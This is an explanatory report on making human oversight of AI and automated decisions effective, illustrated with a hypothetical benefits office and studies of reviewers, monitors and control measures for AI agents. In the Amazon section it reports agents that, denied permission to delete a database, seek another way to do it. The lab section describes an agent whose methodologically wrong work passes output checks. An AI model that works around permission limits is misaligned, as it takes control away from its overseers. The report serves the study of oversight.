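| 10:12 | A reviewer notices two identical payments |
| 10:20 | A colleague confirms that the fault affects every claim |
| 10:50 | They reach a manager who may stop the software |
| 10:53 | The manager stops it |

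The stop takes 53 minutes, and for 30 of them the staff already know what is wrong but can't reach anyone with the authority to act. More training in spotting errors would hardly help, but giving the senior reviewer permission to stop payments would. Whether 53 minutes is too long depends on when the bank collects the payments. The office has time to spare if that happens at 18:00, but would be too late if it happens at 10:30.

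The drill should continue until staff have confirmed that the system has stopped. Knight Capital's staff made their problem worse while trying to fix it, and a rehearsal in a safe copy of the system might have revealed that danger. The office should also hold some drills when the usual team is away, as Citigroup's was when its trader made his mistake.

Drills detect missing authority, broken controls and poor communication. They are less informative about everyday attention, especially if staff know that a drill is coming. They also don't reveal whether people would stop the system unnecessarily, unless some drills involve a harmless event that looks like a fault.

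Results from several tests help to narrow down the cause of a problem:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors but do as well as before without the software | Deference, inattention or reluctance to object |
| They catch fewer seeded errors and do worse without the software | Skill decay |
| They do well on both but can't describe what the system is doing | Loss of situation awareness |
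| They understand the fault in a drill but take too long to stop it | Missing authority or a poor procedure |

### Better than what?

Even with good measurements, an organisation has to decide what counts as successful oversight. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards, which are that person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the person would unaided. In the first block of their own trial, physicians using the AI did not beat the AI alone. In the other three blocks they did, but they did worse than physicians working without it, so they met only the first standard.

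A reviewer can easily beat a bad machine. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so a single correct answer would have been enough. The standard of doing no worse than an unaided person is also easy to meet when the machine is much better than people. If software decides 99% of claims correctly, a reviewer alone 80% and the two together 85%, the reviewer meets this standard. Yet the share of wrong decisions rises from 1% with the software alone to 15% with the reviewer involved. Gaube and colleagues avoid both problems with their goal of synergy, which requires meeting both standards, but few organisations can insist on that for every task.

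The right comparison depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. If the benefits office is considering letting the software decide alone, it should compare the reviewed decisions with the software's own. The EDPS implies the same comparison when it defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. If the office might withdraw the software and return the work to caseworkers, it should compare the reviewed decisions with those caseworkers make unaided. In either case, it should give more weight to the errors that do the most harm.

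The office also has to consider periods when the software fails. Suppose the software gets 2% of claims wrong for eleven months and 30% in the twelfth, after a faulty update. With a reviewer, 2.5% of decisions are wrong in a normal month and 15% in the bad one. Over the whole year, she reduces the share of wrong decisions from 4.3% to 3.5%, but a test in any of the first eleven months would have been evidence for removing her.

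The office gains less from having her approve every claim if it can detect the fault by other means. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because monitoring tools let them follow patterns across many patients. If similar monitoring in the benefits office led someone to repair the software a quarter of the way through the bad month, the software alone would get 2.6% of the year's claims wrong, compared with 2.8% with the reviewer.

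## Choosing which decisions people should keep

Once the benefits office knows how many errors a reviewer catches and how many she adds, it can ask whether anyone should review the decision at all. That depends on what mistakes cost. Let *L* be the cost of an error that nobody catches, *C* the cost of wrongly overturning a correct decision, and *k* the cost of one review. With *e*, *h* and *f* as before, review pays on average when

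*ehL* > (1 − *e*)*fC* + *k*.

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the damage she does plus the cost of her time.

Suppose that the software gets 2% of claims wrong, and that a reviewer who checks every claim catches 70% of the errors but overturns 5% of the correct decisions. In 1,000 claims, she corrects 14 of the 20 errors and overturns 49 of the 980 correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 55. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the office is better off without her review. Before her wages, review saves money only if missing an error costs more than 3.5 times as much as overturning a correct decision. If overturning a correct decision costs £100 and the four minutes she spends on each claim cost £2, a missed error has to cost at least £493, or nearly five times as much, to justify the review.

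The office should apply the test separately to refusals and awards. Suppose that wrongly refusing a family does five times as much harm as paying someone who isn't entitled. When the software proposes a refusal, a missed error is a wrongful refusal and a false override is an undue payment, so *L* is five times *C* and review is worthwhile if the reviewer's time doesn't cost too much. When the software proposes an award, *L* is a fifth of *C* and review does more harm than good. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) builds the same asymmetry into its rule for referring cases to people, and proves that review has diminishing returns if an organisation starts with the cases where it expects to save most.

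*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for data that software reads from financial documents. Review pays if the probability that an item is correct is below

1 − *r* − *k*/*L*,

where *r* is the probability that the item is wrong after review. In the example, *r* is 5.5%, so even free review would pay only for claims that the software has less than a 94.5% chance of getting right. This rule treats every mistake as equally costly and *r* as fixed, although reviewers probably leave more errors in difficult claims.

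The value of *e* should include the software's bad periods. If one month with a faulty update raises the year's average from 2% to 4.3%, a missed error has to do only 1.6 times as much harm as a false override for the same reviewer to be worth having.

The office should also compare the reviewer with better software. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a small test in which one AI model drafted documents and another reviewed them. This cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the drafts without review, and no errors got through either way. A human reviewer would have different costs and catch different errors, but an office with eight reviewers could still work out what software their salaries would buy.

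### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of experiments on combining people and AI. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

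| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person and AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people alone scored 55%, and people working with the AI scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations often buy software for tasks that it does better than their staff.

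These experiments predate current models, so they are now mostly of historical interest. The losses may already have been shrinking at the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but again fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, this time by 0.35. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 effects, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so it doesn't show that the losses have grown. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

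Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. The advantage of working with AI on creative tasks may also be fading. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review of 28 studies, found that working with GPT-3.5 made people more creative, but working with the newer GPT-4 had no significant benefit.

People who are no more accurate than an AI can still be useful if they make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of three-person groups and AI models on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI. The groups were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and the groups wrong on 15.5%. Always choosing the group's answer over Sonnet's would have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to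 62.5%, but someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

Nobody has found a reliable way to know which of the two answers to use. Shi and colleagues tried 260 software setups for choosing between them, and even with the best rule for each setup, the choices were on average slightly worse than always using the better source. Showing people the AI's candidate answers didn't help either. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups without assistance were right 37% of the time and groups with it 21%, although the comparison can't prove that the assistance caused the difference.

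### Justifying the system first

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless, and if it is allowed to, the court's concerns about errors and bias still apply.

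In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly identified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, but he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have been more careful, but Green holds the people who chose to use such software more responsible for the arrest.

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. If the agency intends people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to show in experiments that they can, preferably first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. The right division of work between people and the algorithm depends on how far the agency can trust the algorithm and how much discretion the decision needs.

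| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People decide without the algorithm |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides alone or nearly alone | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |

A critic could reply that experiments in advance reveal only the failures someone thought to test for. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way an AI agent might fail, because developers design agents to handle unspecified tasks. At the child welfare hotline, staff often resisted wrong scores caused by a technical fault that a trial might well have missed. Green acknowledges that case and also wants agencies to keep monitoring an algorithm after they adopt it. The proposal suits benefits software, which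 does the same job every day, better than an agent whose tasks keep changing.

### Limits instead of approvals

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Amazon relies on automated limits instead. It prohibits some destructive actions, caps each agent's access, and narrows it further for each task. Logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf, and whoever deployed the agent is responsible for what it does.

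The evidence on repeated approvals supports him. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each approval takes five seconds, people with that catch rate would spend about ten hours on approvals for every dangerous command they stopped. Software that blocks the deletion of live databases takes none of their time and doesn't become less reliable with repetition.

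But limits stop only the harms that someone foresaw. Brandwine describes agents that fixate on deleting and rebuilding a database they were asked to upgrade. If Amazon tells such an agent that it lacks permission, the agent looks for another way to do it. Explaining that deletion would disrupt a live service works much better, but this depends on the agent's cooperation. Mitchell and colleagues would also dispute that people are bound to do badly at approvals. They blame much of the problem on poor design and recommend interrupting people at a few well-chosen points instead of at every step.

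Amazon itself seems to value human approval in some places. After outages in its online shop in March 2026, it reportedly required additional approvals for changes to about 335 critical systems for 90 days (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*). Amazon denied that senior engineers must sign off on their juniors' AI-assisted changes, according to Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026). It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code, so the episode is weak evidence about AI oversight. The episode does fit the test of whether review is worthwhile. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in one outage, and when *L* is that large, carefully checking a few important changes can be worth the delay.

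### If AI becomes reliable enough

Others expect better-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, to make review unnecessary. The arithmetic supports this view. As the error rate *e* approaches zero, the reviewer has almost nothing left to catch, but she still costs money and overturns correct decisions. If she catches 70% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions, and a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a false override, even free review does more harm than good once fewer than about one output in 1,400 is wrong.

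Fact-checking may already be close to the point where leaving some decisions to people no longer improves accuracy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had online participants judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and left the uncertain statements to people. In a 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still leave some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

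However, someone has to establish that the error rate is low and notice if it rises. Using one AI to check another is less informative if both make the same mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. People also did relatively well at recognising deceptive behaviour by AI. The researchers chose tasks that are difficult for AI models, so human checks may add less on other tasks.

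An aligned system is aligned with particular people, and others may disagree with them. Benefits software might follow the ministry's instructions perfectly while claimants have good reason to object to those instructions, and making the software more accurate wouldn't settle that dispute. If alignment improved, people could therefore stop approving every claim well before they could stop checking samples or choosing the rules.

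### Decisions owed to a person

Some people hold that a human should make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Green cites the scholar Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics and context. An algorithm follows rules fixed in advance, so it can't adapt to a claimant whose circumstances nobody anticipated. Studies also find that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and think it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

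But claimants also want correct decisions. If caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong and the software gets 2% wrong, having caseworkers decide 1,000 claims leads to 60 more wrong decisions. People can also be prejudiced, as some American judges were when they overrode risk scores. Green also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues against a general right to a human decision.

A narrower right would reduce accuracy less. The software could make the first decision, and anyone it refused could ask a caseworker to hear them and decide again. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means to ask or don't know they can. The objection is serious for a family that can't pay its rent while it waits. A caseworker should therefore make the first decision when it requires judgement, as decisions about hardship payments do, or when a mistake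 would be hard to undo. When a refusal depends only on arithmetic, an appeal that claimants can easily use may be enough.

### Alternatives to approving every case

An organisation can involve people without having them approve every decision. Most ways of doing this change one of the quantities in the test.

| Arrangement | Effect | When it leaves people a meaningful role |
|---|---|---|
| Review of exceptions | Raises *e* among the cases people see | They have time to examine each case and a say in what counts as an exception |
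| Random samples | Limits the total cost of review and measures *e* | They can get the system changed or stopped |
| Limits set in advance | Reduces *L* | They understand the work and can tighten the limits |
| Delay before irreversible acts | Reduces *L* by leaving time to undo mistakes | Someone checks during the delay, or the person affected can object |
| Human choice of goals and rules | Determines *L*, *C* and what counts as an error | They see the effects on real cases and can revise the rules |

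The same reviewer can reduce errors if she reviews only exceptions. Suppose a filter selects 100 of the 1,000 claims, and these contain 14 of the 20 errors. If she still catches 70% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions, she corrects about ten errors and introduces about four new ones. Wrong decisions fall from 20 to between 14 and 15, whereas reviewing every claim raised them to 55.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this kind of review for American food benefits. A statistical model ranked households by risk, and an AI pointed to specific discrepancies, such as wages that didn't match a payslip. Using the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as using both. The simulation assumed that checking a discrepancy takes five minutes, that 80% of the discrepancies are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real ones,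 so a reviewer could correct nearly eight errors an hour. Nobody has yet shown that AI can find such errors this reliably.

A filter also misses errors that leave no trace in the file, such as a job the claimant never mentioned. Filters that rely on the AI's own confidence have the added problem that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an answer is correct. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer in Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's confidence would be higher for the correct one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) therefore uses expert evaluations to decide which answers to release, so that the error rate among them stays under control.

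Random samples can reveal what a filter misses. Every month, American states draw a random sample of households that receive food benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits, according to Chohlas-Wood. To estimate a 2% error rate to within one percentage point, the benefits office would need to check about 750 claims, or roughly three each working day for a year. Sampling doesn't help a claimant whose wrongly refused claim isn't in the sample, so the auditors' role is meaningful only if their findings lead to corrections.

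The office might set limits in advance, letting the software award up to £2,000 but never change a claimant's bank details. It should also limit the daily total, because a fault could cause thousands of wrong payments, each below £2,000. The people who set the limits and anyone who decides the cases above them then have the meaningful role. A clerk who raises a limit whenever the software reaches it has no more influence than a reviewer who approves everything.

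Delaying a decision is useful when people can recognise a mistake, but not before the decision would normally take effect. If the software flags someone as no longer entitled, the office could notify the claimant and continue paying for two weeks while she responds. If claimants and caseworkers correct half of the mistakes in that time, the expected loss falls by about half, but the office will pay some people for two weeks too long. It shouldn't delay new awards, since a family waiting for its first payment may be unable to buy food. A delay gives a caseworker a meaningful role only if she has time to read the replies and the authority to continue the payments.

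People also have to choose the goals and rules, including how many overpayments the office should accept to avoid one wrongful refusal. The test depends on that number, which data about the software can't supply. Whoever chooses it affects every claim, usually without meeting a claimant. The policy staff who decided to treat unlabelled payments as regular earnings might have chosen differently after reading ten refusals caused by holiday pay. Their role is meaningful if they regularly see such cases and can change the rule before the next thousand claims arrive.

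## Organising work and practice to preserve judgement

Suppose the benefits office decides that people should keep checking refusals and a selection of awards, while the software pays the rest. It then has to organise the work so that its reviewers can still judge claims five years from now. Many measures have been suggested, but hardly anyone has tested them in office work.

### Three layers

A reviewer who sees one claim at a time can't spot a pattern across thousands. An analyst might, but usually too late to help the current claimant. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers, which they illustrate with an AI tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding and other urgent findings.

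| Layer | Who | What they see | How often | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The images, the patient's details, and the tool's flags and confidence scores | Every scan | Override the tool, rewrite the report, alert the stroke team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Restrict or suspend the tool, order retraining, change protocols |
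| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims | Scheduled audits, and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner and the tool starts to miss small bleeds on its images. A radiologist notices one, corrects the report and moves on to the next patient. Colleagues on other shifts do the same, and each may put the miss down to bad luck. Safety staff can see that the misses have a common cause by comparing corrections across scanners, but only if the corrections were recorded. The clinical lead can then suspend the tool for that scanner and inform the vendor, and a compliance officer can ask whether the tool's approval covered the new scanner.

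Gaube and colleagues also tried their template on hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise can expose such gaps on paper, but nobody has yet compared hospitals with and without the three layers to see which miss fewer bleeds.

### Capping the number of cases

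Few laws limit how many cases a person may check in a day. A US federal rule does so for laboratory staff who examine cells under a microscope, for instance in cervical smears. They may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and under the rule, as Roberson (2012) quotes it in a comment to a government advisory committee, this limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". A supervisor also sets each screener a personal limit, based partly on a recheck of 10% of the slides she called negative, and reconsiders it at least every six months. Proposed revisions to New York's laboratory standards (Wadsworth Center, 2026) contain a stricter cap of 80 gynaecological slides over at least eight hours. Over eight hours, that allows six minutes a slide, compared with just under five for 100 slides.

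Automation made the daily limit on slides harder to set. In 2003 American regulators approved a machine that selects the parts of a slide for a person to examine, and allowed screeners using it to examine up to 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists. Over eight hours, that is less than two and a half minutes per slide. Regulators later began counting a slide as half if the screener looks only at the selected parts, and as one and a half if she also examines the whole slide. The limit on this count is 100 a day. In a recommendation published in CAP Today, a professional society calls this limit "extremely high", says it may harm detection, and advises an average of no more than 70.

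If one slide in five needs the full examination, the average slide counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7, so the society's figure allows 100 slides a day and the official one allows 143. Roberson makes the opposite complaint, that the original rule predates automated screening and should leave room for new technology. The personal limit partly settles the argument because it depends on what a screener misses, not on how fast she can work with the machine.

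The benefits office could use reviewers' catch rates to set its own cap in the same way. It also has to decide what happens to claims that arrive after every reviewer has reached the cap. If the software pays or refuses them on its own, the cap protects reviewers from overload but leaves those claimants without human review.

### An inventory of measures

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen ways to support people who oversee AI agents. Their position paper includes no new trials. They mark two of the measures as new proposals, and the evidence for the others varies a great deal.

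| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Breaks | Laboratory tests since the 1940s: a break restores detection |
| Rotation between aided and unaided work | A simulator experiment (below) |
| Recording one's own view before seeing the advice | Several trials, with mixed results |
| Automated checks and limits | Good for harms that someone foresaw |
| Seeded errors | Good as a test of reviewers; less is known about whether they improve them |
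| Tracking review times and overrides | Easy to measure, hard to interpret |
| Training people to notice their own lapses | Doubtful, since urging people to concentrate didn't help in vigilance experiments |
| Reviewing finished units of work | Proposal, with indirect support |
| Regular practice without AI | Mostly a proposal |
| Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval | Proposal |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal |
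| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | New proposal |

The best evidence for rotation is a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, cited by Mitchell and colleagues. Participants in a flight simulation did two tasks by hand while automation managed the engine gauges, and they missed most of the automation failures they were supposed to notice. Some then took over the gauges for ten minutes, and afterwards they noticed significantly more of the automation's failures than participants who had never taken over. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual work probably restored attention or a sense of what the gauges should look like. It is unknown whether manual work would do the same for someone reading benefit claims.

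Rotation can also mean switching tasks or sharing a long watch among several people. Both give a reviewer a rest from the screen, but only unaided work also gives her practice at deciding claims.

Reviewing finished units means that an agent completes a piece of work and presents all its changes together, instead of asking about each step. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans much more often than its individual requests, perhaps because a whole plan gives them something to judge, or perhaps because plans contain more to object to. In the benefits office, a finished unit would be one household's claim with all its letters, calculations and payments. Approving fifty households on one screen with a single button, as Cigna's doctors did with their batches, would hardly be a review.

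Once the office has deleted useless alerts and replaced others with hard blocks, it can rank the rest by the harm at stake. Deleting an alert is safe only if someone has checked what happened when reviewers ignored it.

### Watching agents in a laboratory

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The fieldwork covers three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it before it starts. Passi also co-wrote the inventory, so the two works aren't independent.

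In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted range, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the researchers went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent all of them, and that this fly happened to be close to average. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Benefits software could similarly get one claim right by reading a typical payslip and ignoring the others, and then get the next claim wrong.

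Such audits take time. Passi and Singh cite another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read.

For live monitoring, the laboratory's lead researcher looked for a few signs that an analysis still made sense. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so two lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong at an earlier stage. This check would miss the error of an agent that confuses programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one. The agent would attach every label to the wrong video frame, but the graph would still look plausible. The team didn't watch its agents continuously, so the example shows what a monitor could look for, but not how well this works. A benefits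 reviewer might use a chart of monthly income in the same way, because holiday pay would stand out as a single spike.

There was disagreement about how much to tell the agent when steering it. With sparse instructions, it had to choose its own method and could make wrong assumptions. Detailed instructions nearly gave it the solution, and someone had to write them. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

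Passi and Singh advise employers to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest its output, and to count this work as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload. They also want contracts that guarantee access to the vendor's logs after an incident. The advice is sensible, but cases from one laboratory can't show how much it would help.

### When overseers do the old job again

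For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They soon found this impossible, and many felt frustrated or useless. One explained that the pages looked like an exam, so she "reverted to old habits".

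The participants then designed better screens on paper. They grouped the answers so that an overseer could start with students who had narrowly failed, or with the AI's lowest-confidence grades. Some left out the "accept" button, because having to accept each answer encourages people to regrade it. One participant had looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and found the work more satisfying than did colleagues who spent their time taking points away.

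Faas and colleagues combined these findings with SMART, a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They produced a list of 12 points for designers to consider, such as varying the cases, showing overseers what their corrections changed, and letting them discuss odd cases with colleagues.

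The study recorded what participants wanted but didn't measure how many errors they caught. Some of their wishes could weaken oversight. Several suggested checking the easiest or most enjoyable tests, and others asked for an AI with a human-like personality, which Faas and colleagues warn might increase bias. Leaving out the "accept" button suits a reviewer who checks a sample. But if nobody has to decide about each refusal, an office can't claim that a person was meaningfully involved in all of them.

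### Authority and incentives

A reviewer with a good screen and enough breaks may still approve a doubtful refusal if her manager wants the queue cleared. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing a system should not benefit when its output is approved. This is difficult with AI agents, because the user overseeing the agent usually wants the task finished. For actions with serious consequences, the employer can have a second person with no stake in the task review them. In the benefits office, the manager responsible for the backlog should not also set the review times or write the reviewers' appraisals.

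The drawback of separation is that a person with no stake in the work may also know less about it. For example, an independent reviewer who has never handled a claim wouldn't know when to object, even though they would be free to do so.

Targets can undo any of these arrangements. If a reviewer has time to check 100 claims properly but her target is 150, whoever set the target has made her cut each check short. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and reward good oversight instead. But rewarding objections would backfire just as a minimum override rate would, so any reward should depend on correct decisions, both to accept and to override the system's output, and on the whole team's results.

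People who stop a system need protection even when they turn out to be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected fault is real, *D* the damage that a stop would prevent, and *K* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*K*.

If *D* is 20 times *K*, a reviewer should stop the software whenever she thinks the chance of a real fault is above about 5%. Most stops made on such slight suspicion will be false alarms, but stopping will still have been the right decision. A manager who reprimands people for false alarms teaches them to wait until they are sure, and by then the payments may have left the bank. The office should instead judge a stop by whether the reviewer's suspicion was reasonable given what she could see.

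### Practice without the machine

Aviation and nuclear power have the most developed rules for keeping up skills that people seldom use. In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA encouraged airlines to promote manual flying, for instance when workload is low. Since 2019, a rule has required American airlines to use simulators to train pilots to fly manually with unreliable airspeed readings, fly slowly, and recover from stalls.

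The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and tests people individually. Reactor operators follow a requalification programme that repeats in cycles of up to two years. They must pass a written examination each cycle and an operating test, held largely in a simulator, every year. To keep an active licence, they must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to duty.

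| Practice | Frequency | Content | Main cost | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual flying on ordinary flights | No fixed amount | Flying without some or all of the automation | Higher workload for the crew | Limited: in a simulator study, pilots who said they rarely practised still flew fairly well by hand |
| Airline simulator training | Initial training, then at set intervals | Unreliable airspeed, slow flight, stalls | Simulators, instructors and time off flying | Addresses gaps that investigators found after Air France 447 |
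| Reactor operators' requalification | Yearly operating test, written examination every cycle | Normal operation and emergencies | A simulator of the control room and crews to cover for those in training | Measures skill, but every operator takes part, so there is no comparison group |

The simulator study also found that airline pilots had more trouble with the reasoning than with handling the aircraft. This suggests that reviewers should focus their practice on finding what is wrong with a file rather than on moving quickly through the screens.

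Some features of these programmes don't suit an office. Pilots and reactor operators rehearse emergencies that have a known correct response, which they must find within minutes or seconds. Benefit claims rarely have such deadlines, the rules change every year, and two good caseworkers may disagree about hardship. No regulator will take away a reviewer's licence if she fails a test. But the office doesn't need an expensive simulator, because reviewers can practise on its thousands of closed claims.

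There is little public evidence that hospitals or software companies regularly schedule work without AI. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies compared work with and without software, but only to measure the software's effects. At Anthropic in 2025, engineers' preferences largely determined which skills they practised. According to Anthropic, engineers delegated tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check. One said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude. People who choose this way keep the skills they enjoy using, which may not be the ones they need to catch an agent's mistakes. An employer who wants to maintain the skills needed to catch mistakes has to select the practice cases.

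### How beginners learn

Beginners have no skill to maintain yet, and there may be fewer of them. In Anthropic's interviews at its customers' companies, people described few layoffs but less hiring. At Anthropic itself, postings for junior jobs have fallen "particularly sharply" since December 2025, according to the company's report as quoted by Token Runner.

An employer can reserve some routine work for trainees even though a machine could do it faster. In the benefits office, a trainee could spend two months deciding closed claims by hand, with an experienced caseworker going through her mistakes. For the next four months, she could decide simple live claims before seeing the software's proposal. After that, she would start reviewing the software's work. If a claim takes her 20 minutes, she will finish about 20 a day, which the software could do almost at once. Her work is a poor investment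 as claims processing, so the office should budget for it as training.

A trainee doesn't have to avoid AI altogether. UT Austin's *AI & Our Work* concludes from Shen and Tamkin's coding experiment that how junior developers use AI determines what they learn. That conclusion is too strong for one short experiment in which people chose how to use AI. Still, it seems reasonable to let a trainee ask AI for explanations after she has attempted a claim, but not for the answer beforehand.

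### A plan for the benefits office

This plan uses invented but plausible figures. Of the day's 600 claims, people check all 150 that the software recommends refusing, 60 awards flagged by a filter, and ten others picked at random. The office adds 12 seeded errors and 12 claims that it knows are correct, which makes 244 checks. These claims are harder than average, so the office allows eight minutes for each instead of four.

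**Staffing.** The checks take 1,952 minutes a day. Each reviewer has 400 minutes a day, and the office plans to use at most 80% of that, or 320 minutes. Practice takes 20 of those minutes, which leaves 300 for checks, so the office needs seven reviewers at work. It employs nine, because on a typical day one is away and another is answering claimants' calls. Each of the seven does about 35 checks a day, and nobody may do more than 40. Any claims left over wait until the next day.

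**Rotation.** Reviewers take a short break every hour and switch between refusals and awards. Each spends about one week in nine on the telephone with people whose claims the office has refused, and can reopen those claims.

Once a fortnight, each reviewer spends half a day deciding ten closed claims, some straightforward and some difficult, without the software's proposal. Two experienced caseworkers have already agreed on the answers. The team completes 180 of these claims every four weeks, enough to estimate its unaided accuracy to within about five percentage points.

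A member of the audit staff who doesn't report to the operations manager writes and places the seeded errors. The office gets a reliable team catch rate about once a month and uses individual results only for feedback.

**Thresholds.** In normal times, a second caseworker confirms about eight of the reviewers' corrections a day. If these corrections occur at random, the office will see 16 or more on about two working days a year, and 24 or more almost never.

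| Signal | Normal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed corrections in a day | 8 | 16 | Slow: hold all refusals overnight and recheck a sample |
| Confirmed corrections in a day | 8 | 24 | Stop all payments and letters |
| Duplicate payments from one fault | None | Any | Stop all payments and letters |
| Team catch rate, monthly | 70% | Below 60% | Slow: cut the cap to 30 checks and find the cause |
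| Unaided accuracy, every four weeks | 85% | Below 75% | Double the practice time |

If a faulty update made errors six times as common, reviewers would reach 24 corrections around the middle of the day. If they had stopped looking for errors, they would reach that number later or never, so the office also needs the catch rate. Any senior reviewer on duty can stop the software without asking a manager. Only the head of the office can restart it, after someone has explained in writing what went wrong.

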